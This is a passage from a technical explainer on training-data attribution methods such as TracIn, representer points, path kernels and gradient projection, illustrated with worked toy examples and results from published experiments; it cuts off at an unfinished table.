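$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z', \theta_{t_i})$$

Here $\theta_{t_i}$ is the i-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate used in training just before it. Pruthi and colleagues assume that between consecutive checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. They also replace the parameters at each visit with those at the next checkpoint.

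Suppose the engineer saves a single checkpoint after the steps on A and B, at θ = 0.06. The gradients there are −0.94 on A, 0.24 on B and −8.46 on the test example.

| Version | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | +0.855 | −0.331 | 0.524 |
| First-order TracIn | +0.900 | −0.324 | 0.576 |
| TracInCP at θ = 0.06 | +0.795 | −0.203 | 0.592 |

B's score shrinks most because the checkpoint comes just after the step on B. By then the model already fits B better, so the gradient on B is smaller than the one used to update θ.

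The 2020 experiments broke the assumption that training visits each example once between checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues used a checkpoint from every 30th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set), so training visited each example about 30 times between the checkpoints they used. TracInCP also drops the factor 1/b, where b is the batch size (1,000 images on CIFAR-10). The scores therefore can't be expected to add up to the fall in loss, though in practice they still rank the training examples. Pruthi and colleagues say that they need the one-visit assumption only for the sum, and that TracInCP is a useful measure without it.

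Scores from a single late checkpoint may not add up to the total change in test loss. Once the one-parameter model has converged to θ = 0.2, the scores are +0.576 for A and −0.576 for B. They sum to zero, as scores do at any checkpoint where the training gradients cancel, even though the test loss fell by 1.62 during training.

On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues compared TracInCP with first-order TracIn for 100 test images. One checkpoint from the middle of training matched first-order TracIn better than the last checkpoint did. Adding more checkpoints improved the match, especially if they came from periods when the loss was falling fast. These results support using several checkpoints, but first-order TracIn is itself an approximation, and the comparison didn't test how well either method predicts the effect of retraining.

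Checkpoints from different periods also show when an example mattered. Wang and colleagues found in their GPT-2 experiments that general text contributed a lot early in training, whatever the test text was. Later, text related to the test example became the main contributor. A method that looks only at the final model cannot separate the two periods.

TracInCP improves on the ideal score in one respect, because it ignores the order in which a particular run visited the examples. Suppose training uses A and then an exact copy of A. The first step has an ideal score of 0.855 and the second only 0.693, because the first step has already changed θ. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in real training runs the ideal scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP gives identical examples identical scores, which brings it closer to the average over many possible orderings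 of the examples.

TracIn can also score examples that were never in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues suggest reading the formula in this case as an estimate of the effect that training on the example at each checkpoint would have had. These scores could help someone choose new data, but they can't explain how the existing model came about.

### What the method retrieved

Pruthi and colleagues applied TracInCP to three other datasets to show what it finds. They state that these applications are "not meant to be an evaluation".

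The largest dataset was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Pruthi and colleagues used three checkpoints and only the last layer of a ResNet-50 to list three proponents and three opponents for each of five test images. The proponents mostly had the same label as the test image. The opponents included castles for a church, French bulldogs for a Boston bull terrier, and a related lizard, broccoli and jackfruit for a chameleon. The model had mistaken one test image, a microphone, for a band-aid. The top proponents for that image showed microphones of a different style, so the researchers suggested adding training images that looked more like it.

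In DBPedia, a model has to sort short descriptions from Wikipedia into 14 categories. The test example described Manuel Azaña, a president of the Spanish Republic, and was labelled "office-holder". The top three opponents were all labelled "artist": a Renaissance poet who was also a politician, a boy-band singer who went into politics, and a musician whose father was a politician. Training on these examples leads the model to associate political words with artists, so it makes sense that it would raise the loss on the Azaña example.

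For both datasets, Pruthi and colleagues first removed training examples that the model misclassified. These examples have a high loss and therefore large gradients, so they rank near the top for many test examples. Removing them is a sensible way to get a readable list, but it makes the published lists tidier than the method's raw output. Representer points have a similar weakness, because high-loss examples also tend to rank highly there.

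The third dataset was California house prices, where the model predicts a number and not a class. Estate agents value a house by looking at recent sales of similar ones, and proponents could play the same role for a model. For houses in Palo Alto, an expensive city near San Francisco, the proponents came from elsewhere in the Bay Area and from Sacramento, San Francisco and Los Angeles. One was on Santa Catalina, an island that also has expensive housing. (The model was trained with Adam, an optimiser that doesn't follow the plain update rule in the derivation.)

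Houses with high self-influence were mostly in densely populated areas. Pruthi and colleagues considered this reasonable because a model can memorise houses there, whereas in sparse areas it has to learn from houses further away. The opposite pattern would have been just as easy to explain, since an isolated house has few neighbours for the model to learn from. Indeed, the blog post *TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021) links high self-influence to mislabelled or rare examples.

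They also describe a Google Assistant model that interpreted spoken commands. The top opponent of "disable my alarm" was "disable my timer", with an alarm active on the device in both cases. They took this as a sign that users often mix up the two words, an ambiguity that someone maintaining the data would want to know about.

### Proponents are not always excitatory

Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a zucchini in a seatbelt as "seatbelt". Representer points usually explain the logit of the predicted class, here "seatbelt". Training images of seatbelts raise this logit, so they are excitatory. But the correct label is "zucchini", so the same images raise the loss, and TracIn counts them as opponents. Zucchini images are inhibitory for the prediction and are proponents. If the model had classified the photograph correctly, zucchini images would have been both excitatory and proponents.

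Representer points can also explain the logit of the correct class, and then the terms usually agree even when the model is wrong. They don't match perfectly, because the loss depends on all the logits. Liu and Pruthi illustrate TracIn with the zucchini photograph. One of the photograph's proponents is a picture labelled "sunglasses" that also contains a seatbelt. They explain that training on this picture pushes the model to distinguish zucchinis from seatbelts.

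Suppose, for example, that the model gives the sunglasses picture probabilities of 0.6 for seatbelt, 0.3 for sunglasses and 0.1 for zucchini. If the last-layer features are never negative, a step on this picture that updates only the last layer changes the test photograph's logits in proportion to −0.6 for seatbelt, +0.7 for sunglasses and −0.1 for zucchini. The picture is therefore inhibitory for zucchini. But the seatbelt logit falls six times as far, so if "seatbelt" was the main competing class on the test photograph, the probability of "zucchini" rises and the loss falls.

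TracIn can also explain a logit or a probability. Liu and Pruthi replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the prediction score, so TracIn can explain inputs that have no label. In the clothing experiment, Li and colleagues computed the exact effect of one step on each training example, and the ranking by loss differed markedly from the ranking by logit.

### Near-copies and the case against removal

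Pruthi and colleagues object to measuring influence by removal because deleting one of several near-copies changes almost nothing. For example, when the one-parameter model is trained without a penalty on 100 copies of A and one B, θ settles at 0.96 and the test loss is 0.007. Deleting one copy of A raises the loss by only 0.00013. The effects of deleting each copy separately sum to 0.013, but deleting all 100 at once raises the loss by 4.49. Ideal TracIn scores from a run that starts at θ = 0 add up to the full 4.49 drop in test loss during training. B's score is negative, so the copies' scores add up to slightly more than 4.49.

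Several later papers reach the same conclusion about removal. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves it for a simplified setting where the data fall into groups and one example is enough to cover a group. If every group has at least two members, removing any single example has no effect, so every example gets a value of zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a toy dataset in which only a point that forms its own cluster has a non-zero removal effect. The explanation in *Integrated Influence* (2025) is that deleting an example removes only the information unique to it.

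Scoring each copy of A by its effect when added without the other produces the opposite error. Starting with B alone, adding one A lowers the test loss by 1.62, and adding a second lowers it by only another 0.88. The two scores add up to 3.24, but the copies together lower the loss by only 2.50. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this kind of double counting as a problem for methods that add up individual scores. An example's effect depends on what else is in the training set, so a single number can't describe a copy's effect both with and without the other copy present.

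These results count against removing one example at a time, but not against retraining in general. In the simplified setting with groups, the Shapley value computed over retrained models divides a group's value equally among its members. Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that retraining measures what an example contributes to the training procedure on average and so can't explain the particular model produced by one run.

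The better measure depends on the use. Wang and colleagues argue that some owners of training text should receive a share of royalties, even when a model's output doesn't closely resemble their text. Removal effects would be a poor basis for such payments, because two owners of nearly identical texts might each get nothing. But a high score would mislead someone deciding whether to delete one of a hundred copies.

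Two of the four TracIn authors and two representer-paper authors later worked together on *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses case deletion, the removal of training examples, as its main test because its main application is finding examples to remove or modify to fix mistakes. It deletes the top-ranked examples as a group, since fixing a prediction may require changing more than one, and averages over several retraining runs to reduce noise.

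Deleting a group of examples answers much of the objection about copies. TracInCP gives exact copies the same score, so if one ranks near the top, the others do too, and a large enough group will include them all. The scores can then help choose which group to delete, even though they are a poor guide to the effect of deleting any one member. But if there are more copies than the test deletes, the prediction may barely change, and the test would wrongly count against the method.

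*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the change in test loss when some data are left out as a natural "ground truth". Li and colleagues dispute that there is a single ground truth. They used a linear classifier with a unique best solution, so they could calculate the effects of different interventions accurately. Removing an example and giving it extra weight still produced different rankings. The effect of one training step was almost uncorrelated with the effect that influence functions describe, in which the model reaches a new optimum. TracIn's results can therefore differ from those of removal even when its approximations are good.

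A third use is finding the documents that support a fact a language model has stated. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests methods directly on this task, on the grounds that the effects of removing training examples are noisy and that matching them does not guarantee better retrieval. Redundant training text lowered performance on this task too, so testing retrieval instead of removal does not by itself solve the problem of near-copies.

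## A shared form: example weight times similarity

TracIn and representer points measure different things, but their formulas are nearly the same on a network's last layer. Both multiply a weight, which depends on how badly the model fits the training example, by the similarity between the training example's features and the test example's features.

### Why a gradient dot product splits in two

Write $g_i = \partial L_i/\partial \Phi_i$ for the slopes of example i's loss with respect to its logits. In a linear last layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is $g_i f_i^\top$, as in the proof of the representer theorem. This is an *outer product*, a table whose entry in row j and column k is $g_{ij}f_{ik}$. To take the dot product of two such tables, one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the sum factorises:

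$$\sum_{j,k} g_{ij}f_{ik}\,g_{tj}f_{tk} = (g_i\cdot g_t)\,(f_i\cdot f_t)$$

At one checkpoint, the last-layer TracIn score of training example i for test example t is therefore $\eta\,(g_i\cdot g_t)(f_i\cdot f_t)$. The representer value for class j, if the model was trained on the labels with a penalty, is $-g_{ij}(f_i\cdot f_t)/(2\lambda n)$. Combining the two gives

$$\text{TracIn} = 2\lambda n\eta \sum_j (-g_{tj}) \times (\text{representer value for class } j)$$

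In the one-parameter model with λ = 0.25, the representer values at θ = 1/6 are +2.5 for A and −2.0 for B. The prediction of 0.5 is 2.5 below the correct answer, so $-g_t$ is 2.5, and 2λn is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, TracIn at the same θ gives 0.1 × 2.5 × 2.5 = +0.625 for A and −0.5 for B. When the model has a single output, the extra factor $-g_t$ is the same for every training example, so it can only rescale the scores and, if the output is too high, reverse their ranking.

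With several classes, the factor can reorder the examples. For the cross-entropy loss, $-g_{tj}$ is 1 − p for the correct class and −p for every other class, where p is the probability the model gives that class. For example, the picture of sunglasses was inhibitory for "zucchini" but still a proponent of the zucchini photograph. Its representer values were in the proportion −0.1 for zucchini, −0.6 for seatbelt and +0.7 for sunglasses. If the model gives the photograph probabilities of 0.15, 0.8 and 0.05 for these classes, the weighted sum is −0.085 + 0.48 − 0.035 = +0.36, which is positive even though the zucchini term is negative.

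In a 2022 paper on language data, Yeh and colleagues write influence functions, representer points and TracIn in the same form: a loss term for the training example, a similarity, and a loss term for the test example. For representer points the test example's loss term is 1, so they avoid the near-zero scores that influence functions give for confident, correct predictions.

### All layers: a kernel that changes during training

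The same argument works for the whole network if one replaces the last-layer features with the gradients of the output. For a model with one output, the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta L_i = g_i \nabla_\theta\Phi_i$, so the dot product of two loss gradients is

$$g_i\, g_t\, K_\theta(i,t), \qquad K_\theta(i,t) = \nabla_\theta\Phi_i\cdot\nabla_\theta\Phi_t$$

where $K_\theta$ is the neural tangent kernel at parameters θ. (With several outputs the kernel is a matrix with a row and a column for each class, and the score is $g_i^\top K_\theta(i,t)\, g_t$. In the last layer this matrix is just the feature similarity times the identity, so the factors separate.) TracInCP is a sum of such terms, one per checkpoint.

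In the one-parameter model, the tangent kernel is always the product of the two inputs. In a deep network, it changes during training, so the sum over checkpoints no longer reduces to one weight times one similarity. Suppose a training example's weight $-g_i$ is 1 at an early checkpoint and 0.1 at a late one. Its similarity to one test example is 2 at the early checkpoint and 4 at the late one, while its similarity to another is 4 and then 2. If the learning rate is 1 and we explain the output instead of the loss, its scores for the two test examples are 2.4 and 4.2. The similarities add up to 6 for both test examples, so multiplying that total by a single weight can't produce both scores.

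### Domingos's path kernel

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) uses this sum to describe a model's prediction. A *kernel machine* predicts by adding up an input's similarities to stored training examples, each multiplied by a weight. Domingos proved that in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent gives any differentiable model a similar form.

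The proof follows the output on one test example through training. Let s be the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With the loss summed over the training set, the parameters move at the rate $-\sum_i g_i\nabla_\theta\Phi_i$. By the chain rule, the test output then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi_t}{ds} = -\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,K_{\theta(s)}(i,t)$$

Adding up these changes over the whole run gives the final output:

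$$\Phi_t^{\text{final}} = \Phi_t^{\text{initial}} - \sum_{i=1}^n \int g_i\,K_{\theta(s)}(i,t)\,ds$$

Each term in the sum is TracIn applied to the output, in the limit of infinitely many tiny steps. To get the form of a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the *path kernel*, which is the total similarity over the run, $\int K_{\theta(s)}(i,t)\,ds$. The weight of example i is then the average of $-g_i$ over the run, weighted by the example's similarity to the test example at each moment.

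Because of that last step, the result is weaker than its title claims. In the example with two test inputs, the path kernel is 6 for both, but the weights are 0.4 and 0.7. An ordinary kernel machine's weights don't depend on the input, but Domingos acknowledges that his do. His constant term, which is the output of the untrained network, also depends on the input. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), a paper on quantum machine learning, therefore treats it as an open question whether such models are kernel machines or a broader class.

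The theorem also explains little about how deep networks learn. The gradients that serve as features change during training, and computing the path kernel requires training the network first, so the kernel already contains whatever the network learned about representing its inputs. This weakens Domingos's argument that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of the data.

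As a way of dividing a prediction, the sum has a further peculiarity, which the one-parameter model makes visible. Starting from θ = 0 without a penalty, θ reaches 0.2 almost at once and stays there, but the shares keep growing:

| Training time | A's share | B's share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.52 | −1.92 | 0.60 |
| 10 | +24.12 | −23.52 | 0.60 |
| 100 | +240.12 | −239.52 | 0.60 |

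The model cannot fit both A and B, so each example's gradient stays nonzero even after the two cancel, and both continue to add to the sum. In a network that fits every training example, the gradients shrink and the shares grow much more slowly.

### An exact version for real training steps

The path-kernel formula is only approximate for real training, which takes steps of finite size. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed this error. Within one step, the parameters move in a straight line, in a direction fixed by the training gradients at the start of the step. The change in the test output is therefore exactly that movement multiplied by the test example's *average* gradient along the line.

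Averaging the test-loss gradient over the step also makes first-order TracIn exact. In the step on A from θ = 0 to 0.1, this gradient goes from −9 to −8.1 and averages −8.55. Multiplying 8.55 by the step of 0.1 gives 0.855, which is A's ideal TracIn score. The first-order estimate was 0.900.

Bell and colleagues tested their formula on a small network with three classes of artificial data. By averaging over 100 points along each training step, they reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, using a single point per step, which amounts to the earlier path-kernel formula, did not match the network's predictions well, but using 200 points matched them closely. The method is demanding because it needs the parameters from every training step and the gradients of every training example at each one.

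The result is one kernel machine per training step. To merge these into one, Bell and colleagues need each example's loss derivative to stay constant during training. For cross-entropy, they achieve this by treating the log-softmax, which turns logits into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The derivative is then −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every training example therefore has the same weight for its own label, and the kernel accounts for all differences in importance. If the log-softmax is treated as part of the loss instead, the merger fails. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) keeps the exact sum without reducing it to a single kernel.

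Exactness doesn't make the division unique either. Bell and colleagues note that one could also move between two sets of parameters by changing one parameter at a time, and the outputs would be the same. The shares may differ, though. Suppose the output is the product of two parameters, and one training step moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first training example is responsible for the change in the first parameter, and the second example for the change in the second. Along the straight line, each example gets half of the new output of 1. If the first parameter changes before the second, the first example gets 0 and the second gets 1.

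Experiments by Bell and colleagues also suggest caution in reading the shares as explanations. Training points near the boundary between classes tended to contribute more, and the points with high kernel values were not simply those closest to the test point. They concluded that most contributions to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. A large share may therefore reveal little about what a training example has in common with a test example.

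### Generalized representers and their axioms

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, approached the shared form from the other direction. They listed properties that any attribution score should have, and asked which scores have them. Their *axioms* are:

- **Efficiency:** the scores of all training examples add up to the prediction.
- **Self-explanation:** a training example with a score of zero on itself has a score of zero on every other example.
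- **Symmetric zero:** if two examples both have non-zero scores on themselves, and one has no effect on the other, then the other has no effect on it.
- **Symmetric cycle:** multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples gives the same result in both directions.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change to the test input causes only a tiny change in the score.
- **Irreducibility:** for any group of training examples, the table of their scores on one another has a determinant of at least zero.

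Their Theorem 7 says that a score satisfies all of these except efficiency if and only if it has the form

$$\text{score of } i \text{ on } t = \alpha_i\,K(i,t)$$

for some weights α and some continuous kernel K. Tsai and colleagues call such scores *generalized representers*.

The proof recovers the weights from the scores. If the product form holds, the score of A on B divided by the score of B on A must equal $\alpha_A/\alpha_B$, because the similarity cancels. In the one-parameter model with λ = 0.25, the two scores are 5/3 and −2/3, and their ratio of −2.5 equals 5/6 divided by −1/3. The proof therefore gives one reference example a weight of 1 and finds the other weights by multiplying ratios along a chain of examples. The symmetric cycle axiom ensures that every chain gives the same answer. Dividing the scores by the weights leaves a symmetric function, which is a kernel by the last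 two axioms.

The efficiency and continuity axioms are easy to defend, but the symmetric cycle axiom is hard to justify except as a restatement of the product form. It is trivially true for two examples, and it is not obvious why anyone assigning credit should require it for three. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law, but this analogy does not justify the axiom.

For a single example, the determinant in the irreducibility axiom is the example's score on itself, so the axiom requires that score to be non-negative. But B's score on itself in the one-parameter model is −1/3 × 4 = −4/3, because its label lowers its own prediction. Any training example with a negative weight and a non-zero similarity to itself breaks the axiom in the same way, although the theorem allows negative weights. The theorem therefore seems to need a correction, such as applying the axiom to the kernel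 instead of the scores, but the product form is unaffected.

The theorem leaves out efficiency, the most intuitive axiom, and several popular methods fail it. Influence functions have the product form, with the kernel $\nabla_\theta\Phi_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\Phi_t$. In the one-parameter model at θ = 0.2, their scores for the output are +0.96 for A and −0.96 for B, which sum to zero rather than to the prediction of 0.6.

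TracInCP, in its original form with loss gradients on both sides, fits the other axioms well. Its score is the dot product of two vectors, one for each example, made by scaling the example's loss gradient at each checkpoint by the square root of the learning rate and joining the results. The score is therefore a kernel that compares labels as well as inputs, and every training example has a weight of 1. Continuity also requires the gradients to be continuous. If the kernel may depend on labels, how a score is divided into weight and similarity is partly a choice.

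The axioms also don't specify which kernel or weights to use. They describe a large family of methods, and choosing one takes other arguments or experiments.

### Three ways to get the weights

Given a kernel, Tsai and colleagues offer three ways of computing α.

The *surrogate derivative* is the slope, at each training example, of the loss from fitting a kernel machine to the model's outputs with a penalty. With last-layer features as the kernel, this fitting step is the refit that Yeh and colleagues used for representer points.

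The *target derivative* requires no refit and sets each example's weight to $-g_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the original loss at the trained model's output. Influence functions use these weights.

*Tracking* adds up the slopes during training. Each time a step uses example i, the example's weight changes by $-g_i$ times the learning rate, divided by the batch size. This is close to TracIn, but it combines the accumulated weights with a single kernel, so it stores one running total per example instead of saved checkpoints. In the two-step run from θ = 0, A's weight is 0.1 and B's is −0.02. Their shares of the test prediction are +0.30 and −0.12, which add up to the actual prediction of 0.18. The sum is exact because this model's kernel never changes, but it would be approximate in a deep network.

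The three procedures can give very different answers for the same model:

| Weights | A's share | B's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate derivative (λ = 0.25) | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0.50 |
| Target derivative at θ = 0.2 | +2.40 | −2.40 | 0 |
| Tracking, training time 1 | +2.52 | −1.92 | 0.60 |

Tsai and colleagues justify the target derivative as an approximation to the surrogate derivative, since the surrogate's outputs should be close to the model's and the model's outputs close to the labels. This argument is weak because the gap between the refitted and original outputs and the gap between the output and the label can both be small but differ in sign, as they do for B in the table.

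Tracking gives shares closer to the representer values from training on the labels with a penalty. Those values were +2.5 and −2.0 for λ = 0.25, and about +24.1 and −23.5 for λ = 0.025. The tracked shares at training times of 1 and 10, respectively, are almost the same as these. The reason, which Tsai and colleagues point out, is a well-known correspondence between stopping gradient descent early and penalising large weights. In this model, a training time of s acts much like a penalty with 2λn = 1/s.

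### Many weights, one model

Even with the kernel fixed, the model's predictions don't determine the example weights. In the one-parameter model, θ equals $\alpha_A + 2\alpha_B$. For any number c, adding 2c to $\alpha_A$ and subtracting c from $\alpha_B$ leaves θ, and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

For the model with λ = 0.25, all of these are valid divisions of the prediction of 0.5:

| c | $\alpha_A$ | $\alpha_B$ | A's share | B's share |
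|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6 | −1/3 | +2.5 | −2.0 |
| −1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −2/5 | 1/30 | 1/15 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| −5/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | +0.5 |

One row gives all the credit to A and another gives it all to B. The row with c = −2/5 contains the weights from refitting to the model's outputs.

Tsai and colleagues prove in general that adding to α any vector v with **K**v = 0 changes no prediction on any input, where **K** is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples. With last-layer features, nonzero vectors of this kind exist whenever there are more training examples than features. For a layer with 512 features and 50,000 training images, the example weights can change in at least 49,488 independent directions without affecting any prediction. The tangent kernel has as many features as the network has parameters, so there may be no such directions.

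The predictions alone therefore don't determine the weights, which also depend on the procedure used to find them. Training on the labels with a penalty gives weights that measure how strongly each example pulls on the model at the end of training. Refitting with a squared loss gives the smallest weights (in total squared size) that reproduce the refitted model. The first choice is clearly connected to what the training examples did, while the second is mainly a mathematical convenience.

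### Which combination finds harmful examples

Tsai and colleagues compared the combinations by case deletion. They trained small convolutional networks to separate two classes, such as aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 5,000 to 6,000 training examples per class. For each test example, they removed the training examples to which a method gave the most negative scores, up to 10 percent of the training set, and retrained the network. The figures below are the average rise in the prediction score over several deletion sizes, and a better method should produce a larger rise. Toxicity is a set of online comments, and AG News is a set of news articles.

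| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26* | 0.75* |
| TracInCP, 7 checkpoints | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Tracked weights, last-layer kernel | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tracked weights, tangent kernel | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
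| Tracked weights, influence kernel | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42* | 0.92* |

\* Last layer only, because the full calculation was too expensive for the text models.

On CIFAR-10, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about ±0.2. Representer points clearly perform worst, TracInCP and influence functions are too close to tell apart, and tracked weights with the influence kernel perform better than both.

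The table also helps to locate the weakness of representer points. On CIFAR-10, replacing the refitted weights with tracked ones while keeping the last-layer kernel raises the score from 1.65 to 2.26. Switching to the tangent kernel of the whole network then raises it to 3.26. On MNIST, nearly all the improvement comes from the weights. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison with the tangent kernel fixed, the score also depended on the weights: 2.27 with the surrogate derivative, 2.81 with the target derivative and 3.26 with tracking. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss gradients become less informative once training has converged, so it helps to collect them during training.

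The kernel's score also depends on when in training it is computed. With tracked weights, the tangent kernel scored 1.35 on CIFAR-10 before training, 2.67 halfway through and 3.26 at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent merely selects from features present at the start.

These were small networks with two classes and a single output. The TracInCP scores explained that output rather than the test loss, so the comparison didn't test the extra factor that can reorder examples in larger classifiers. Influence functions may also have done poorly on text because they were restricted to the last layer.

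### Variants without the refit or with other penalties

*Local Jacobian expansion*, the method of Sui and colleagues, avoids the refit. The Jacobian here is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last-layer weights. Near a stationary point $\Theta^*$, this gradient changes roughly in proportion to the distance from it, at a rate given by the Hessian H. Starting from nearby weights $\Theta^\dagger$, one can therefore estimate the stationary point as

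$$\Theta^* \approx \Theta^\dagger - H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L_i(\Theta^\dagger)$$

The correction is a sum over training examples, so it can be divided among them. In the one-parameter model without a penalty, suppose $\theta^\dagger$ is 0.1. The gradients there are −0.9 on A and 0.4 on B, and the Hessian is 2.5. A moves θ by +0.18 and B moves it by −0.08, which takes θ from 0.1 to exactly 0.2. For the test prediction of 0.6, this assigns +0.54 to A and −0.24 to B. The remaining 0.3 comes from the starting point, and dividing the whole prediction between A and B requires another rule for splitting that remainder.

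The method needs no penalty. DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, a page in an attribution library's documentation, describes computing the inverse Hessian with the same routines as influence functions. Yeh and colleagues (2022) likewise consider the method very similar to influence functions on the last layer.

Other models call for a different penalty. *Sparse* models use a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* extends the theorem to this case. For a linear model with inputs $x_i$ and penalty $\lambda\sum_k|\theta_k|$, the gradient condition for each non-zero weight is

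$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i x_{ik} + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\theta_k) = 0$$

Multiplying by $|\theta_k|$ turns the last term into $\lambda\theta_k$, which one can again move to the other side. The prediction for a test input becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(-\frac{g_i}{\lambda n}\Big)\sum_k |\theta_k|\,x_{ik}\,x_{tk}$$

The example weight is the same as before, up to the scaling of λ, but the similarity now counts each feature in proportion to the size of its weight. If a spam filter uses only 50 words out of 10,000, only those 50 count toward the similarity between two emails.

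*Low-rank* models are common in recommender systems, where they summarise a large table of users and films with a short list of numbers for each user and each film. The corresponding penalty is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values. With this penalty, the theorem allows two similarities. One divides a predicted rating among other users' ratings of the same film, giving more weight to users with similar tastes. The other divides it among the same user's ratings of other films, giving more weight to similar films. Both sets of contributions add up to the same prediction, and the paper proposes averaging them.

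## Checkpoints, layers and compressed gradients

Gradients of the whole network did better than last-layer features in the deletion tests by Tsai and colleagues, but they take a lot of computation and memory. TracInCP requires one for every training example at every checkpoint, and each has as many entries as the network has parameters. Engineers reduce this burden by using few checkpoints, compressing the gradients, or keeping only those of certain layers, and all of these choices change the scores.

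### Choosing checkpoints

Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, and taking more of them where it falls fastest. They advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates. Checkpoints from after convergence add little, because the loss gradients are tiny by then.

Gradients of the cross-entropy loss shrink quickly as the model fits its examples. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on both a training example and a test example of the same class. The gradient of each loss with respect to the two logits is (−0.4, +0.4), and the dot product of the two gradients is 0.32. Once both probabilities reach 0.999, the dot product is 0.000002, which is 160,000 times smaller. A training example at 0.998 then scores twice as high as one at 0.999 that is equally similar to the test example,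 although the model fits both almost perfectly. This is one reason scores from the final model alone can be noisy, as Pruthi and colleagues warn.

A single checkpoint can also miss examples that mattered earlier or later in training. On CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues ranked deliberately mislabelled images by self-influence at three checkpoints. More of the mislabelled deer and frogs ranked near the top at epoch 30, while more of the mislabelled trucks did at epoch 150. The researchers suggest that the network learns different classes at different points in training.

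The learning rate in the formula seems to matter less. It fell by a factor of 1,000 during the CIFAR-10 run, so weighting checkpoints by it should make the last ones hardly count, yet weighting all checkpoints equally found mislabelled images about as well. Pruthi and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the learning rate out of the code. The two weightings may also have performed alike because the late gradients were too small to matter with either.

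Some recent work uses only one checkpoint. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, choose fine-tuning data for language models using a checkpoint from a short training run on 5 percent of the candidate examples. This avoids the tiny gradients of a converged model, but it can't show which examples become useful later in training.

### Random projection

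TracIn uses gradients only through their dot products, so a shorter vector will do if it roughly preserves them. *Random projection* multiplies a gradient with p entries by a random matrix G with d rows, where d is much smaller than p, and leaves d numbers. Pruthi and colleagues draw each entry of G from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The average of $G^\top G$ over all possible draws is then the identity matrix, so for any two gradients u and v

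$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)\cdot(Gv)\big] = u^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[G^\top G\big]\,v = u\cdot v$$

The projected dot product is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average, but a single draw can be far off. For example, the dot product of u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2) is 5. We can compress each vector to one number by giving its two entries random signs and adding them, using the same signs for both vectors. If the two signs match, the product is 4 × 3 = 12, and if they differ, it is 2 × (−1) = −2. These average to 5, but each is off by 7.

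With d rows of normal entries, the variance is $(\lVert u\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2 + (u\cdot v)^2)/d$, so using more rows reduces the error. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error is 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. Projection therefore works well for finding the strongest proponents and opponents, but it can't reliably order the many examples whose scores are close to zero.

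In a large network, even G is too big to store. With 100 million parameters and 4,096 rows, it would have about 400 billion entries. For gradients of this size, *Under the Influence* (2026) splits the projection into blocks of +1 and −1 entries, which preserve dot products as well as normally distributed entries do.

The guarantee covers plain dot products, which TracIn uses, but not influence functions, where the inverse Hessian can turn a small projection error into a large error in the score. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) notes that the usual argument is not enough here and works out when projection is still safe.

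Another form of compression, the *random mask*, keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries and drops the rest. It doesn't mix parameters together, so it also suits optimisers that rescale each parameter separately. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much masks reduce accuracy, using a method related to TracIn that tracks each example's effect through the later updates of AdamW, a common optimiser. The table gives the rank correlation between the method's scores and the measured effects of leaving out one training sequence at a time.

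| Entries kept per layer | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B | Time on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
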